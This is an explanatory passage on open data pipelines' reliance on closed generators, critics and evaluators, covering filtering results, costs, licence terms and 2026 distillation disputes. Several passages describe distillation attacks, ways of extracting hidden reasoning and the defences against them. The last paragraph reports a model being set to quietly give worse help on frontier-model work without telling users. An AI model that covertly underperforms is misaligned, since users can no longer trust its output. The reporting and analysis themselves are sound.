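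To test answer filters, the team had the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers in each subject, with up to 16 answers to a question. They then applied a filter and drew 31,600 examples from the remaining answers. Some filters used GPT-4o mini as the critic to judge whether an answer was correct, pick out the answers that agreed with the majority, or reject answers with overlong paragraphs or more than one language. Other filters kept the eight shortest or the eight longest answers to each question. Another filter was a fastText classifier, a small, fast program that sorts text by its words and short phrases. The team had trained it to prefer DeepSeek-R1's answers to GPT-4o mini's. For code, they also tried keeping only answers that contained a marked block of Python.

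There were two baselines. One used all 63,200 answers, twice as many as the filtered sets, and the other used 31,600 answers chosen at random. The average scores, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5, were:

| Subject of the training data | All 63,200 answers | Random 31,600 | Best filter | Answers GPT-4o mini judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 42.2 | 39.8 | 42.3 (fastText) | 40.7 |
| Maths | 41.9 | 41.6 | 41.1 (shortest, or one language) | 40.0 |
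| Science | 38.3 | 36.5 | 37.5 (longest) | 35.6 |

No filter clearly beat using everything, so the project dropped answer filtering from its pipeline. The best filter did beat a random baseline of equal size, by 2.5 points for code and 1.0 for science, although the best of seven or eight filters will look good partly by luck. In code, a filter could therefore make up for discarding half of the data, but this was no reason to discard it if the project could train on everything.

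Filtering by GPT-4o mini's judgments of correctness worked worse than random selection for maths and science. The critic's prompt contained only the question and answer, without a reference solution, and the answers came from a stronger reasoning model. The critic may have rejected right answers to hard questions, or the wrong answers may have contained useful working. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and the critic's t and f were not reported. The result is evidence against this critic on this data, and a better critic might have done better.

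Filtering the questions before DeepSeek-R1 answered them worked much better. For maths, the team had GPT-4.1 mini answer each question and kept the questions with the longest responses. This scored 41.9, against 35.2 for random questions. The same method gained 2.1 points for science. For code, keeping the questions that GPT-4o mini rated hardest gained 3.3 points.

This and another of the project's results seem to contradict the findings on difficulty and coverage. Training on the two best sources of code questions gave an average of 41.3, while spreading the same number of examples over sixteen sources gave 36.4. But OpenThoughts targeted hard problems in three subjects, and each extra source had ranked lower in earlier tests. Pandia and colleagues kept the pool fixed and, on Tülu 3, tested a broad range of skills. Variety is useful when it covers what the finished model will have to do.

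The choice of generator also mattered more than the answer filter. Guha and colleagues compared three open-weight models as teachers (the models that write the answers). QwQ-32B was the best in all three subjects. It beat DeepSeek-R1 by 1.9 points for code and 2.6 for maths, even though DeepSeek-R1 is stronger on several of the benchmarks.

In a follow-up, *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found something similar for agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer over many steps. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on sets of 10,000 recorded attempts and averaged its scores on three benchmarks. The closed GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five teachers on these benchmarks, but the model trained on its attempts averaged 11.9, while the one trained on attempts by the open-weight GLM 4.7 averaged 18.2.

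Raoof and colleagues also repeated the test of question filters. Training on the tasks to which GPT-5 gave the longest responses produced a score of 17.4, against 14.1 for random tasks. Training on those with the shortest responses produced 16.0, also above random, so difficulty may not explain the whole gain. To filter the recorded attempts, they tried simple rules instead of a critic. Dropping attempts with fewer than five turns produced a score of 19.9, and dropping those that had run out of time produced 18.4. Longer attempts still helped when they trained on the same total amount of text.

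### When the generator fails more often

The formula suggests that answer filters should help more when the generator often fails. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) provides a comparison. Wu, Zhang and colleagues used old recordings of coding agents to rebuild the folders of files the agents had worked in, then had Qwen3.7-Max write new tasks and attempt them. An agent wrote automatic tests for each task, and the filter kept only attempts that passed every test, so the critic was a program written by a model.

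Some tasks involved one folder, or workspace. Harder ones required the agent to study the code in a second workspace and adapt it. The team fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on all the attempts or only on those that passed, and measured its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Each score is the mean of six evaluation runs, and the margins show the variation between runs:

| Tasks | Attempts that passed | Trained on all attempts | Trained on passing attempts |
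|---|---|---|---|
| One workspace | 72.3% | 56.0 ± 3.3 (35,100 examples) | 56.4 ± 2.6 (25,400 examples) |
| Two workspaces | 49.2% | 53.2 ± 2.1 (7,100 examples) | 55.4 ± 2.7 (3,500 examples) |

Filtering changed little on the easier tasks. On the harder ones, it gained 2.2 points with half the data. The formula predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak. If the margins are standard deviations, the standard error of the 2.2-point gain is about 1.4, so chance could explain it. The two groups of tasks differ in length and number as well as pass rate. Because filtering reduced the amount of training data for the harder tasks, a random half of the attempts would have been a fairer control and might have shown a larger benefit.

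The filter for the easier tasks removed more than a quarter of the training data with no clear gain or visible loss in quality. Training on less data saves computing time, though that saving must be weighed against the work of writing and running the tests.

Wu and colleagues also used tests in longer sessions, where a simulated user made a series of requests. When an attempt failed, the simulated user complained about the fault and the agent tried again. Training on sessions with this feedback gave an average pass rate of 76.9% on the checks in a multi-round coding benchmark, compared with 73.2% for the same number of sessions without it. The margins were 1.4 and 2.6 points, respectively. Here the tests helped the generator produce better examples, and the recorded sessions kept many of the failures along with the repairs.

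Replacing the old attempts altogether made a much larger difference. Training on 35,800 of the original recordings lowered the model's average score across two evaluation set-ups from 47.0 to 36.7. When Qwen3.7-Max attempted the recovered tasks afresh, training on the same number of new attempts raised the average to 52.1 without any filtering. The team did not test how far filtering could have improved the original recordings. Still, the 15.4-point gap between the two sets is far larger than any gain from filtering in these experiments, so a project with poor responses and access to a stronger generator should probably try new responses before it looks for a better critic.

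## Which parts of open data pipelines rely on closed models?

Open projects have given up closed generators more readily than closed critics, and many still have a closed model grade the finished model's chat answers. The table below covers eight pipelines, four of them from three further papers. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, trained its own versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. *Olmo 3* (2025) covers later models that the institute pretrained itself. These have a Think version, which reasons at length before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. *MAGPIE* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used an open-weight chat model to write both the instructions and the responses.

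| Project | Generator | Critic | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (2023) | Closed: text-davinci-003 | No model | People |
| AlpaGasus (2023) | Closed: reuses Alpaca's data | Closed: ChatGPT | Closed: GPT-4, plus people |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Mostly closed: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed: GPT-4o | Automatic tests; AlpacaEval 2 for chat |
| Magpie (2025) | Open: Llama 3 | Open: Llama 3 8B and reward models | Closed: GPT models |
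| OpenThoughts (2025) | Open: QwQ-32B | Closed for questions: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini; none for answers | Automatic tests |
| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | Open: QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 | Mostly programs; Qwen3 32B for chat | Automatic tests; AlpacaEval 2 for chat |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | Mixed: GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Qwen3 and others | Closed for about half of the preference pairs: GPT-4.1 | Automatic tests; AlpacaEval 2 for chat |
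| FineInstructions (2026) | Open: Llama 3.3 and small models trained on its output | Open: Flow Judge, plus a closed moderation service | Closed: GPT-5 mini, GPT-4 Turbo |

Four of the eight pipelines use only open generators, but only Magpie also avoids closed critics. Five of the eight use AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a GPT model compares the trained model's answers with a baseline model's, as Xu and colleagues explain. Closed evaluators probably persist because new scores are comparable with older ones only if the same model graded both. Maths and code don't need a model to grade them, since a program can compare an answer with the known one or run the code.

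These projects are well documented but not a representative sample, and the order has exceptions. For example, Li and colleagues were already using LLaMA models for both generation and selection in 2023.

### Closed labels in UltraFeedback and Tülu 3

Much of the later work on preference pairs copies UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset. UltraFeedback took about 64,000 prompts from existing collections, gathered four responses to each from a varied pool of open and closed models, and used a GPT-4-class model as the critic.

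Lambert and colleagues adapted this method for Tülu 3, after a supervised fine-tuning stage that also relied heavily on closed models. They gathered 939,344 prompts for that stage. To get varied tasks, they gave GPT-4o short descriptions of imaginary people, such as a machine learning researcher, and asked it to write a problem to suit each one. GPT-4o also wrote the solutions to about 220,000 maths problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the programs for 35,000 coding tasks. Where a public dataset already had responses, the team kept those written by people or by leading models such as GPT-4o, and used GPT-4o to replace the weaker ones.

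To make preference pairs, the team drew four models at random for each prompt and had each write a response. Some pairs included a response from the Tülu model. GPT-4o rated every response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the preferred one, and the team picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. If the averages were 4.5, 4.25, 3 and 2.5, the pair could be 4.5 against 2.5, or it could be 4.5 against 4.25, which teaches the model very little.

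Lambert and colleagues chose GPT-4o largely for convenience, citing its ease of use, price per request and speed in bulk. It only slightly outperformed the largest open-weight critic in their comparison.

A high rating from GPT-4o did not guarantee that a response followed its instructions. The team made more than 66,000 pairs whose prompts had explicit constraints, such as a fixed number of paragraphs, and used programs to check whether the preferred responses met them. About 26,000 did. GPT-4o may often have had no compliant response to choose from, so this figure does not measure its accuracy. Adding the verified pairs raised the score on IFEval, which tests such constraints, by only one point and slightly lowered the average across benchmarks. The final dataset used unverified pairs.

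Tülu 3's last training stage used reinforcement learning on tasks such as maths problems. It gave a reward only when a program confirmed the answer, so it needed no model as critic.

### What Olmo 3 replaced, and what it kept

For Olmo 3 Think, the Allen Institute switched to open generators. QwQ-32B wrote most of the roughly 2.3 million responses for supervised fine-tuning, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote those for chat and safety. Programs did much of the filtering, for instance by checking whether a response met its constraints. But the filtering still relied partly on a closed model, GPT-4.1, which wrote the tests used to select which of QwQ-32B's Python solutions to keep.

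The team labeled the preference pairs for Think with a rule instead of a critic. The rule, called delta learning, assumes that a much stronger model writes the better response. The team chose it because UltraFeedback's method works best with a varied pool of models, and few reasoning models show their full reasoning. Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred response to each of 200,000 prompts, and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. The two models averaged 83.2 and 35.1 on ten benchmarks, so the assumption should usually hold on hard questions. On easy questions, both responses may be right, and the label then reflects only a difference in style or length.

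The contrast between preferred and rejected responses was essential. Further supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone lowered an early Olmo model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. *Olmo 3* cites SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, as an earlier case of pairing responses from models of unequal reasoning ability.

For Olmo 3 Instruct, the team first tried to improve the older method with newer generators and a newer critic, GPT-4.1 in place of GPT-4o. The average scores on nine benchmarks were:

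| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous model, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer generators, GPT-4.1 as critic | 55.4 |
| The same, always including weak models' responses | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 pairs, no critic | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 pairs and GPT-4.1 pairs together | 60.4 |

The upgrade did not improve results until the team made the rejected responses worse. The team attributes this to the newer generators all being so good that the chosen and rejected responses differed little. A rule that used no critic then did as well as the best version with GPT-4.1. Combining the rule with GPT-4.1 added another 2.8 points, but about 70% of that gain came from a single benchmark, BigBenchHard, so the average makes the case for keeping the closed critic look broader than it is.

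The final preference data for the 7B Instruct model combines both sources. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 125,000 Qwen3 pairs, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 chose from the responses of 23 open models, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. It also finds that training only on the GPT-4.1 pairs produced less sycophantic agreement (endorsing whatever the user believes) than training only on the Qwen3 pairs. Dropping a closed critic can therefore change behaviour that an average score does not capture. Both kinds of pair tended to favour the longer response, so for chat the team kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

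Elsewhere, Olmo 3 Instruct continued to use closed generators. Responses from GPT-4.1 replaced older ones from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI models also wrote the tool-use examples, which make up about a tenth of the fine-tuning prompts and teach a skill the institute's previous models lacked. For web searches, GPT-5 selected the questions and carried out the searches that the new model was trained to imitate.

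For reinforcement learning in both versions of Olmo 3, the institute used an open critic, Qwen3 32B. The model scored chat responses between 0 and 1, using a reference answer where one existed. The institute used a closed critic at another stage of the same project.

### Magpie: instructions from an almost empty prompt

Magpie exploits the conversation format of chat models. A normal request to Llama 3 contains a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's question, and markers that close that turn and open the model's. Xu and colleagues sent only the first marker. Llama 3 continued with a plausible question, such as one about materials for building a nest, and ended the turn. The researchers then sent the question back in the normal format and recorded the answer. They varied the randomness to get diverse questions but always took the most probable next word for the answers.

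Using the Magpie method, Llama 3 8B produced three million instruction-response pairs in 206 GPU-hours, at an estimated cost of $0.12 per thousand pairs. Llama 3 70B produced one million in 614 GPU-hours, at an estimated $1.10 per thousand. For a comparison with Self-Instruct, the 8B model generated 100,000 pairs by each method. The model trained on the Magpie pairs scored 20.2% on AlpacaEval 2, against 7.2% for the one trained on the Self-Instruct pairs. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to Self-Instruct's seed tasks, whose patterns limited the variety of the new instructions.

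The filter used open models throughout. Llama 3 8B rated the quality of each instruction in five steps from "very poor" to "excellent" and did the same for its difficulty. A reward model scored the response, and a model that measures similarity of meaning found repeated instructions. For the 70B data, the standard filter dropped instructions rated below "average", repeats and responses with very low rewards, then kept the 300,000 longest responses. The team trained Llama 3 8B on several selections:

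| Selection from the 70B data | Examples | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 300,000 | 21.7% | 15.9% |
| Unfiltered | 1,000,000 | 24.2% | 16.7% |
| Standard filter | 300,000 | 25.1% | 18.9% |
| Standard filter without the quality ratings | 300,000 | 23.9% | 18.3% |
| Stricter ratings, no selection by length | 338,000 | 24.9% | 18.4% |

Filtering helped, but most of the gain remained without Llama 3's quality ratings. The difference of 1.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 is within the margin of error, so it is weak evidence that the ratings helped. On the 8B data, a different filter raised one score by 0.7 points and lowered the other by 0.9. Filtering the 70B data also lowered the share of IFEval prompts on which the model met every constraint, from 33.8% to 29.8%.

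Open critics made more difference to the preference data. For each of 100,000 instructions, Llama 3 70B wrote five responses, and the open reward model ArmoRM picked the best and the worst. DPO on these pairs doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score to 50.1%. With another open reward model, FsfairX, the score was 43.5%. A GPT model judged all these comparisons, so Magpie still relied on a closed model to evaluate its dataset, though not to build it.

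The method also reproduces the generator's mix of subjects. Few of the instructions called for reasoning. A model trained on the filtered 70B data scored 47.9% on GSM8K, a test of school maths, compared with 71.7% for Meta's Llama 3 8B chat model. Adding another 150,000 Magpie examples on maths, code and reasoning raised the Magpie-trained model's score to 63.1%.

### FineInstructions: filtering a billion pairs

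*FineInstructions* produced about a billion instruction-response pairs, enough to pretrain a model on them alone. At this scale, it used a large open model mainly to train small ones. The pipeline started with 21.5 million queries from chat logs, forums and search engines. OpenAI's moderation service removed the harmful ones, and a further step removed those that overlapped with common benchmarks, leaving about 18 million.

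Llama 3.3 70B turned about 50,000 of these into templates, with blanks in place of specific details. A one-billion-parameter model trained on those examples converted the rest. A search model then matched each web document with six templates that the document could fill and answer. For example, a document about dental problems in diabetics turns a template about the effects of a certain medical condition into a question about diabetes.

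Another small model, with three billion parameters, filled in the blanks and extracted the answer. It was first trained on about 100,000 examples written by Llama 3.3 70B. It then produced new examples, which Llama 3.3 70B screened, and the final version was trained on about 100,000 that passed. At least 80% of each answer had to come word for word from the document. To save computing time, the small model wrote only the first and last words of a long passage, and a program copied in the rest. Copying from the document also limits how much a generator can make up.

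Flow Judge, which has 3.8 billion parameters, then removed pairs that scored below 4 out of 5. In practice it also caught badly filled templates and answers that the document did not support. To measure its effect, the team pretrained models of 1.8 billion parameters on data with and without this filter, using two collections of documents:

| Source text | Filter | MixEval | MixEval-Hard | MT-Bench-101 (out of 10) | Head-to-head wins for the filtered version |
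|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 billion tokens | No | 30.1% | 20.2% | 2.6 | |
| 23 billion tokens | Yes | 31.7% | 19.2% | 2.8 | 46.5% |
| 300 billion tokens | No | 33.3% | 21.8% | 3.6 | |
| 300 billion tokens | Yes | 33.0% | 21.8% | 3.9 | 61.4% |

The filter clearly improved open-ended answers on the larger collection but hardly changed scores on MixEval, which tests mostly knowledge and reasoning. On the smaller collection, the filtered version did slightly worse in the head-to-head comparison. GPT-5 mini and GPT-4 Turbo graded these tests. Even without the filter, FineInstructions scored well above ordinary pretraining on MixEval, so most of that advantage came from how the team generated the data.

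### Inherited dependence

A project can avoid closed models and still use data or models that depend on them. Olmo 3 Think's preference responses all came from Qwen3 models, but at least 21,755 of the 200,000 prompts came from Tülu 3 sets that GPT-4o had written in the voice of imaginary people. Magpie generated its data with Llama 3 chat models, which Meta trained on more than ten million examples that it keeps private, so outsiders cannot tell how many of those examples came from closed models.

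Critic models may also rely on closed models. Flow Judge is a distilled model, and its open weights do not show which model it learned its standards from. Publishing the training data makes this kind of dependence easier to find but does not remove it. Tülu 3 and the Swiss model Apertus were both released with their training data, and Tülu 3's contains a lot of text generated by GPT-4o.

Open generators also leave traces in the data they produce. The Olmo team deleted responses that mentioned other developers, and reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values.

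NVIDIA's Nemotron project can reduce this dependence at the critic stage. With *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA released the reward model it used for reinforcement learning, so other developers can run that critic themselves. NVIDIA also published much of its training data. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it added instructions for reproducing the evaluation and tested six open models under the same settings as its own models.

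Some of NVIDIA's data comes with licence conditions, however. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a model trained partly on an NVIDIA instruction dataset, notes that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models generated the examples. Anyone who distributes a model trained on those examples must follow the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. A project that replaces a closed generator with an open-weight one can therefore still be bound by another developer's terms.

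## What does a project gain and give up by using a closed critic?

A closed critic lets a project start filtering almost immediately. The developers write a scoring prompt, send each example to the model's owner and pay for the input and output text. In exchange, they accept the owner's contract, prices and timetable for replacing models, and they share their data with another company.

### What the project gets

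By using a closed critic, a project mainly gains good judgment without having to train a critic itself. In Raschka's comparison of December 2026, closed models were about three months ahead of open-weight ones. The comparison used an index of general ability, so closed models' lead as critics may be larger or smaller.

A project can also switch a closed critic to a new criterion by rewriting its prompt. Chen and colleagues switched ChatGPT from rating accuracy to rating helpfulness by changing one field in the prompt. A reward model or a fine-tuned critic may need new training examples to do the same. General-purpose open-weight models follow prompts too, so a closed critic has this advantage only over specialised critics.

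Developers who call a closed model, as the Tülu 3 team did largely for convenience, don't have to buy or rent GPUs, the processors that run large models, or keep them in use between jobs. But other companies host open-weight models and charge by the token, which is just as convenient.

A closed critic's contract can also provide legal protection. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic defends paying customers against claims that the service or its outputs infringe someone's intellectual property, as long as the customer has kept to the terms. Developers who download open weights usually get no such promise. This protection matters less for a critic than for a generator, because a bare score is unlikely to infringe anybody's copyright.

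### The cost of a million verdicts

Suppose a project wants to score one million examples. Each request has 1,000 tokens, including the scoring prompt, and each verdict has 100. That makes a billion tokens in and 100 million out. If the prices per million tokens are p_in and p_out dollars, then

$$\text{cost} = 1{,}000\,p_{in} + 100\,p_{out}$$

The table applies this formula to round prices assumed for illustration, so a project should substitute current prices before it sets a budget. The last column assumes that the critic writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict.

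| Critic | Assumed price per million tokens, in / out | Verdict only | Reasoning, then verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading closed model | $5 / $25 | $7,500 | $32,500 |
| Cheap closed model | $0.25 / $2 | $450 | $2,450 |
| Hosted open-weight model | $0.20 / $0.60 | $260 | $860 |

At these prices, switching from the leading closed model to the cheap closed one saves $7,050 on bare verdicts, and switching from that to the open-weight model saves another $190. The model's size therefore affects the bill far more than whether its weights are public. Reasoning more than quadruples the cost of the leading model. Customers pay for that reasoning even when the owner restricts access to it, a practice O'Shei (2026) objects to in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. A project can save money by having the open-weight model score everything and sending only the doubtful cases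 to the leading closed model. This would cost about $1,010 in total if a tenth of the cases were doubtful.

The saving in training costs may not cover the critic's fee. Filtering Alpaca's data cut the cost of training AlpaGasus's smaller model by $22.53. If all 52,002 requests had been the size assumed here, scoring them would have cost about $390 with the leading model and $23 with the cheap one. A project can spread the fee over many models trained on the same filtered data, but if it trains only one small model, it has to justify an expensive critic by the quality of the result.

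Prices can also change while a project is running. Anthropic can raise its published rates with 30 days' notice, and OpenAI's price changes take effect 14 days after it posts them. This hardly affects a filter that runs once, but it could disrupt the budget of a dataset that grows for years.

### What the contracts allow

Anthropic forbids customers to use its service to build a competing product, which includes training competing AI models. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement forbids customers to use output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services. In 2025, Google's Gemini API terms also barred developers from using the service to develop competing models.

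OpenAI and Anthropic both give customers ownership of the outputs, but the restriction still applies because customers have agreed not to use the outputs in that way. Both companies also define output broadly enough to cover anything the model returns, so a critic's score of 4.5 counts as output.

Their wording applies differently to three things a project might do:

| Use of the closed model | OpenAI | Anthropic |
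|---|---|---|
| Training a competing model on its text | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Training a critic on its scores | Allows it for a classifier that the customer keeps private; unclear for a published critic | Unclear in the commercial terms; the usage policy requires permission |
| Using its scores only to select data for a competing model | Probably forbids it | Probably forbids it |

The first row is clear except for the word "competing", which neither company defines. A general chat assistant plainly competes with ChatGPT, while a model that sorts a museum's catalogue probably doesn't. A research model with public weights is harder to classify, since anyone can turn it into an assistant.

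OpenAI makes an exception for critics. Customers may use output to develop models meant primarily to "categorize, classify, or organize data", provided they do not distribute those models or offer them commercially to others. A small model trained to reproduce GPT scores seems to qualify while it stays inside the organisation. If the project publishes the weights, the exception no longer applies, and permission depends on whether the critic competes with OpenAI's products. A critic that writes long explanations may also fall outside the exception, because it does more than classify data.

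Anthropic's commercial terms contain no such exception. *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article for developers, explains that the terms incorporate a separate usage policy, which forbids customers from training an AI model on outputs without permission. That rule applies whether or not the model competes, so it covers a critic trained on Claude's scores.

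AlpaGasus is an example of the third use. Its model learned from Alpaca's responses and not from anything the critic wrote, so a project like it might argue that it did not train on the critic's output. That argument is weak against OpenAI's wording, since selecting training data is an ordinary part of developing a model. It is not much stronger against Anthropic's ban on using the service to build a competing product. But neither company explicitly mentions filtering, so a project that plans to publish a general-purpose model would be wise to get written permission.

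When a critic picks the better response in a preference pair, it both selects data and provides a training signal, because DPO trains directly on the critic's verdicts. Reinforcement learning also trains on them when it uses the critic's scores as rewards. A project that says it uses a closed model "only for filtering" should therefore check whether the model's verdicts also enter the training loss.

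A group that downloads published scores may never have accepted the model owner's terms, and a contract generally binds only those who agree to it. The original customer is still bound. Anthropic also forbids customers to support anyone else's attempt to do what the clause prohibits.

The restrictions also depend on the kind of account. OpenAI's *Education terms* prohibit extracting output automatically and using it to develop competing models. A student who runs a scoring script through such an account could break the first rule even if the finished model doesn't compete with OpenAI's.

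Each company lets customers fine-tune a model through its own service. The exemption in Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* applies only if the training is solely for the customer's use of that service. A project can get a better-adapted critic this way, but it is still a closed model.

### The distillation dispute of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to them using network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies, but the post does not include the underlying records.

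DeepSeek was responsible for more than 150,000 of the alleged exchanges, about 1% of the total. In some of them, it asked Claude to grade responses against a rubric, so that Claude served as a critic and reward model for another model's reinforcement learning. Anthropic gives no separate count of these grading requests, but it lists them alongside attempts to copy Claude's reasoning, so it evidently believes competitors can extract scores as well as text.

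For data filtering, 150,000 exchanges is not many. AlpaGasus needed a third as many to filter one small dataset. Anthropic describes the signs of distillation as a very large volume of repetitive requests focused on a few capabilities valuable for training. A permitted filtering job can look much the same, because it sends the same rubric repeatedly with different examples.

The alleged campaigns grew during the year. Cornelißen reports that Anthropic named seven Chinese laboratories in September and attributed more than 151 million requests between May and July to Alibaba alone.

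In October, Anthropic reported early evidence that its new defences had reduced the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the company measured the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract, so the figure does not show how many scores or finished answers they can still collect.

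Anthropic focused its defences on Claude's reasoning because it is so useful for training. Models trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, against 71.8% for models trained on summaries of it, as 许 reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. To protect the reasoning, Anthropic stops API accounts created after August 31, 2026 from editing Claude's record of a conversation with the newest models, and it uses classifiers to block attempts at extraction. Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

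The safeguards also affect legitimate customers. 许 reports that some developers have to update their software for the new rules on conversation history, and that the classifiers sometimes block harmless requests. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for requests blocked by any safeguard with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If a project sent a million harmless requests while filtering data, such a safeguard would block fewer than 1,000 of them.

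However, the errors may not fall evenly across a dataset. One technique that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek was asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished response. Asking a critic to explain why a worked solution is right or wrong is fairly similar, so these requests may be more prone to errors than requests for only a number.

OpenAI followed in November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O’Shei reports that in the company's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If a customer edits an earlier message in a conversation, the API now drops the reasoning that followed it.

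An ordinary filter can work without the critic's reasoning because the score is in the final answer. The new limits matter more to a project that wants to know why its critic rejected an example, or to train an open critic on the closed model's reasoning. The project can still ask for a short explanation, but this may differ from the reasoning that led to the score.

Using a closed critic may expose a project to accusations from the provider. In an unconfirmed case from late November, an anonymous poster on the forum Hacker News wrote that Anthropic had accused the poster's company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. According to the post, the company trained no models but ran automatic benchmarks whenever it changed its AI settings. Cornelißen notes that the poster did not publish Anthropic's message and that Anthropic had not commented by November 26. Several readers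 thought someone might have stolen the company's access key and sent traffic under its name. A project could answer such an accusation more easily if it used separate keys for each task and logged its requests.

### The security case and the objections to it

American developers build safeguards to stop people from using their models to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic argues that a competitor that distills these models, by training on their outputs, may gain the dangerous abilities without the safeguards. If the competitor then releases the weights, those abilities spread beyond any single government's control. Anthropic adds that distillation helps foreign laboratories undercut the purpose of US export controls on chips and makes their progress look more independent than it is.

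The October post gives the example of Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese developer Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* also treats distillation as a safety issue with consequences for national security. It supports this with an experiment, described by O’Shei, in which models trained on exact reasoning outperformed models trained on high-level summaries in coding and defensive security work.

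These results are good evidence that a model can learn skills from another model's detailed reasoning, but much weaker evidence that it can learn them from scores. A score from 1 to 5 contains at most 2.3 bits of information, so a million scores take up less than 300 kilobytes, while a million pages of reasoning would fill gigabytes. A model can still learn a good deal from scores in reinforcement learning, where it makes its own attempts and learns which ones succeed. The security argument is therefore stronger for a critic that grades a rival's attempts at hacking tasks than for one that discards bad answers about vitamin C.

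Some researchers who build open models doubt that distillation explains as much as the companies suggest. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, the newsletter run by Lambert of the Tülu 3 project, calls the number of exchanges a crude measure of their effect. Adding another model's outputs to a training pipeline is hard, and outputs from a given teacher sometimes make the student worse. This is consistent with Raoof and colleagues' results, in which GPT-5.3-Codex, a strong model, was a poor teacher. Even if distillation often fails, it can still be valuable to a laboratory with the staff and computing power to make it work.

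The legal objection starts from copyright. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) compares distillation to a student building a course from notes on a professor's public lectures. Karim points out that copyright requires a human author, as a US court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. If nobody holds copyright in an AI model's answers, training on them does not infringe copyright under traditional doctrine. Copyright also doesn't protect ideas, systems or methods of operation, and distillation copies behaviour rather than code. A bare numerical score seems to have an even weaker claim to protection than a written answer.

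This argument does not remove the contract's restrictions, because a customer can break a promise about how to use an output even if no one owns copyright in it. Anthropic may also suspend a customer whom it reasonably believes to be breaking the rule on competing models, without first winning a lawsuit. It accepts no liability for the resulting losses, including lost data.

O'Shei objects to hiding a model's reasoning because developers use it to follow what an automatic process is doing, and it is often where they first see that something has gone wrong. If a critic misunderstood the rubric, as ChatGPT did with the banana in Alpaca's data, readable reasoning could help developers notice before the critic had scored the whole dataset.

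The companies also have a commercial interest in keeping competitors from copying their models. That does not refute the security argument, and the defences cost money. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue, equivalent to trillions of tokens, by refusing distillers' business. Still, a rule against training any competing model protects a company's market whether or not the new model is dangerous. A narrower rule, aimed at hazardous abilities and hidden reasoning, would address most of the security argument and leave projects freer to use closed critics to filter ordinary instruction data.

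### A critic that changes or disappears

OpenAI retired text-davinci-003, the model that generated Alpaca's data, in January 2024. Anyone can still use the examples because the Stanford team published them, but nobody outside OpenAI can produce more with the same model. Similarly, if the owner of a closed critic retires it, a project can keep the old scores but cannot score new examples to exactly the same standard.

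The contracts give little protection against this. OpenAI may update its services and promises to notify customers only if an update materially reduces what a service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the agreement, but ending it does not restore the old model. Anthropic can end its agreement with any customer without cause on 30 days' notice. It can also suspend access if serving the customer would become materially more expensive.

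A small change in how a critic scores examples can greatly change which ones a filter keeps. If a new version of ChatGPT had scored all of Alpaca's examples half a point higher, AlpaGasus's filter would have kept about 39,000 of them instead of 9,229. A project would notice an increase that large, but it could easily miss a scoring change that affected only one subject.

Owners can also alter a model's behaviour for certain customers without retiring it. Willison (2026) reported on a blog that in June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Fable 5 would give less effective help with requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as work on pretraining pipelines. Anthropic would do this without telling the user, through methods that included changing the prompt and adjusting the model's internal signals. It estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1%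 of organisations. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and Anthropic reversed the policy after an outcry from researchers.

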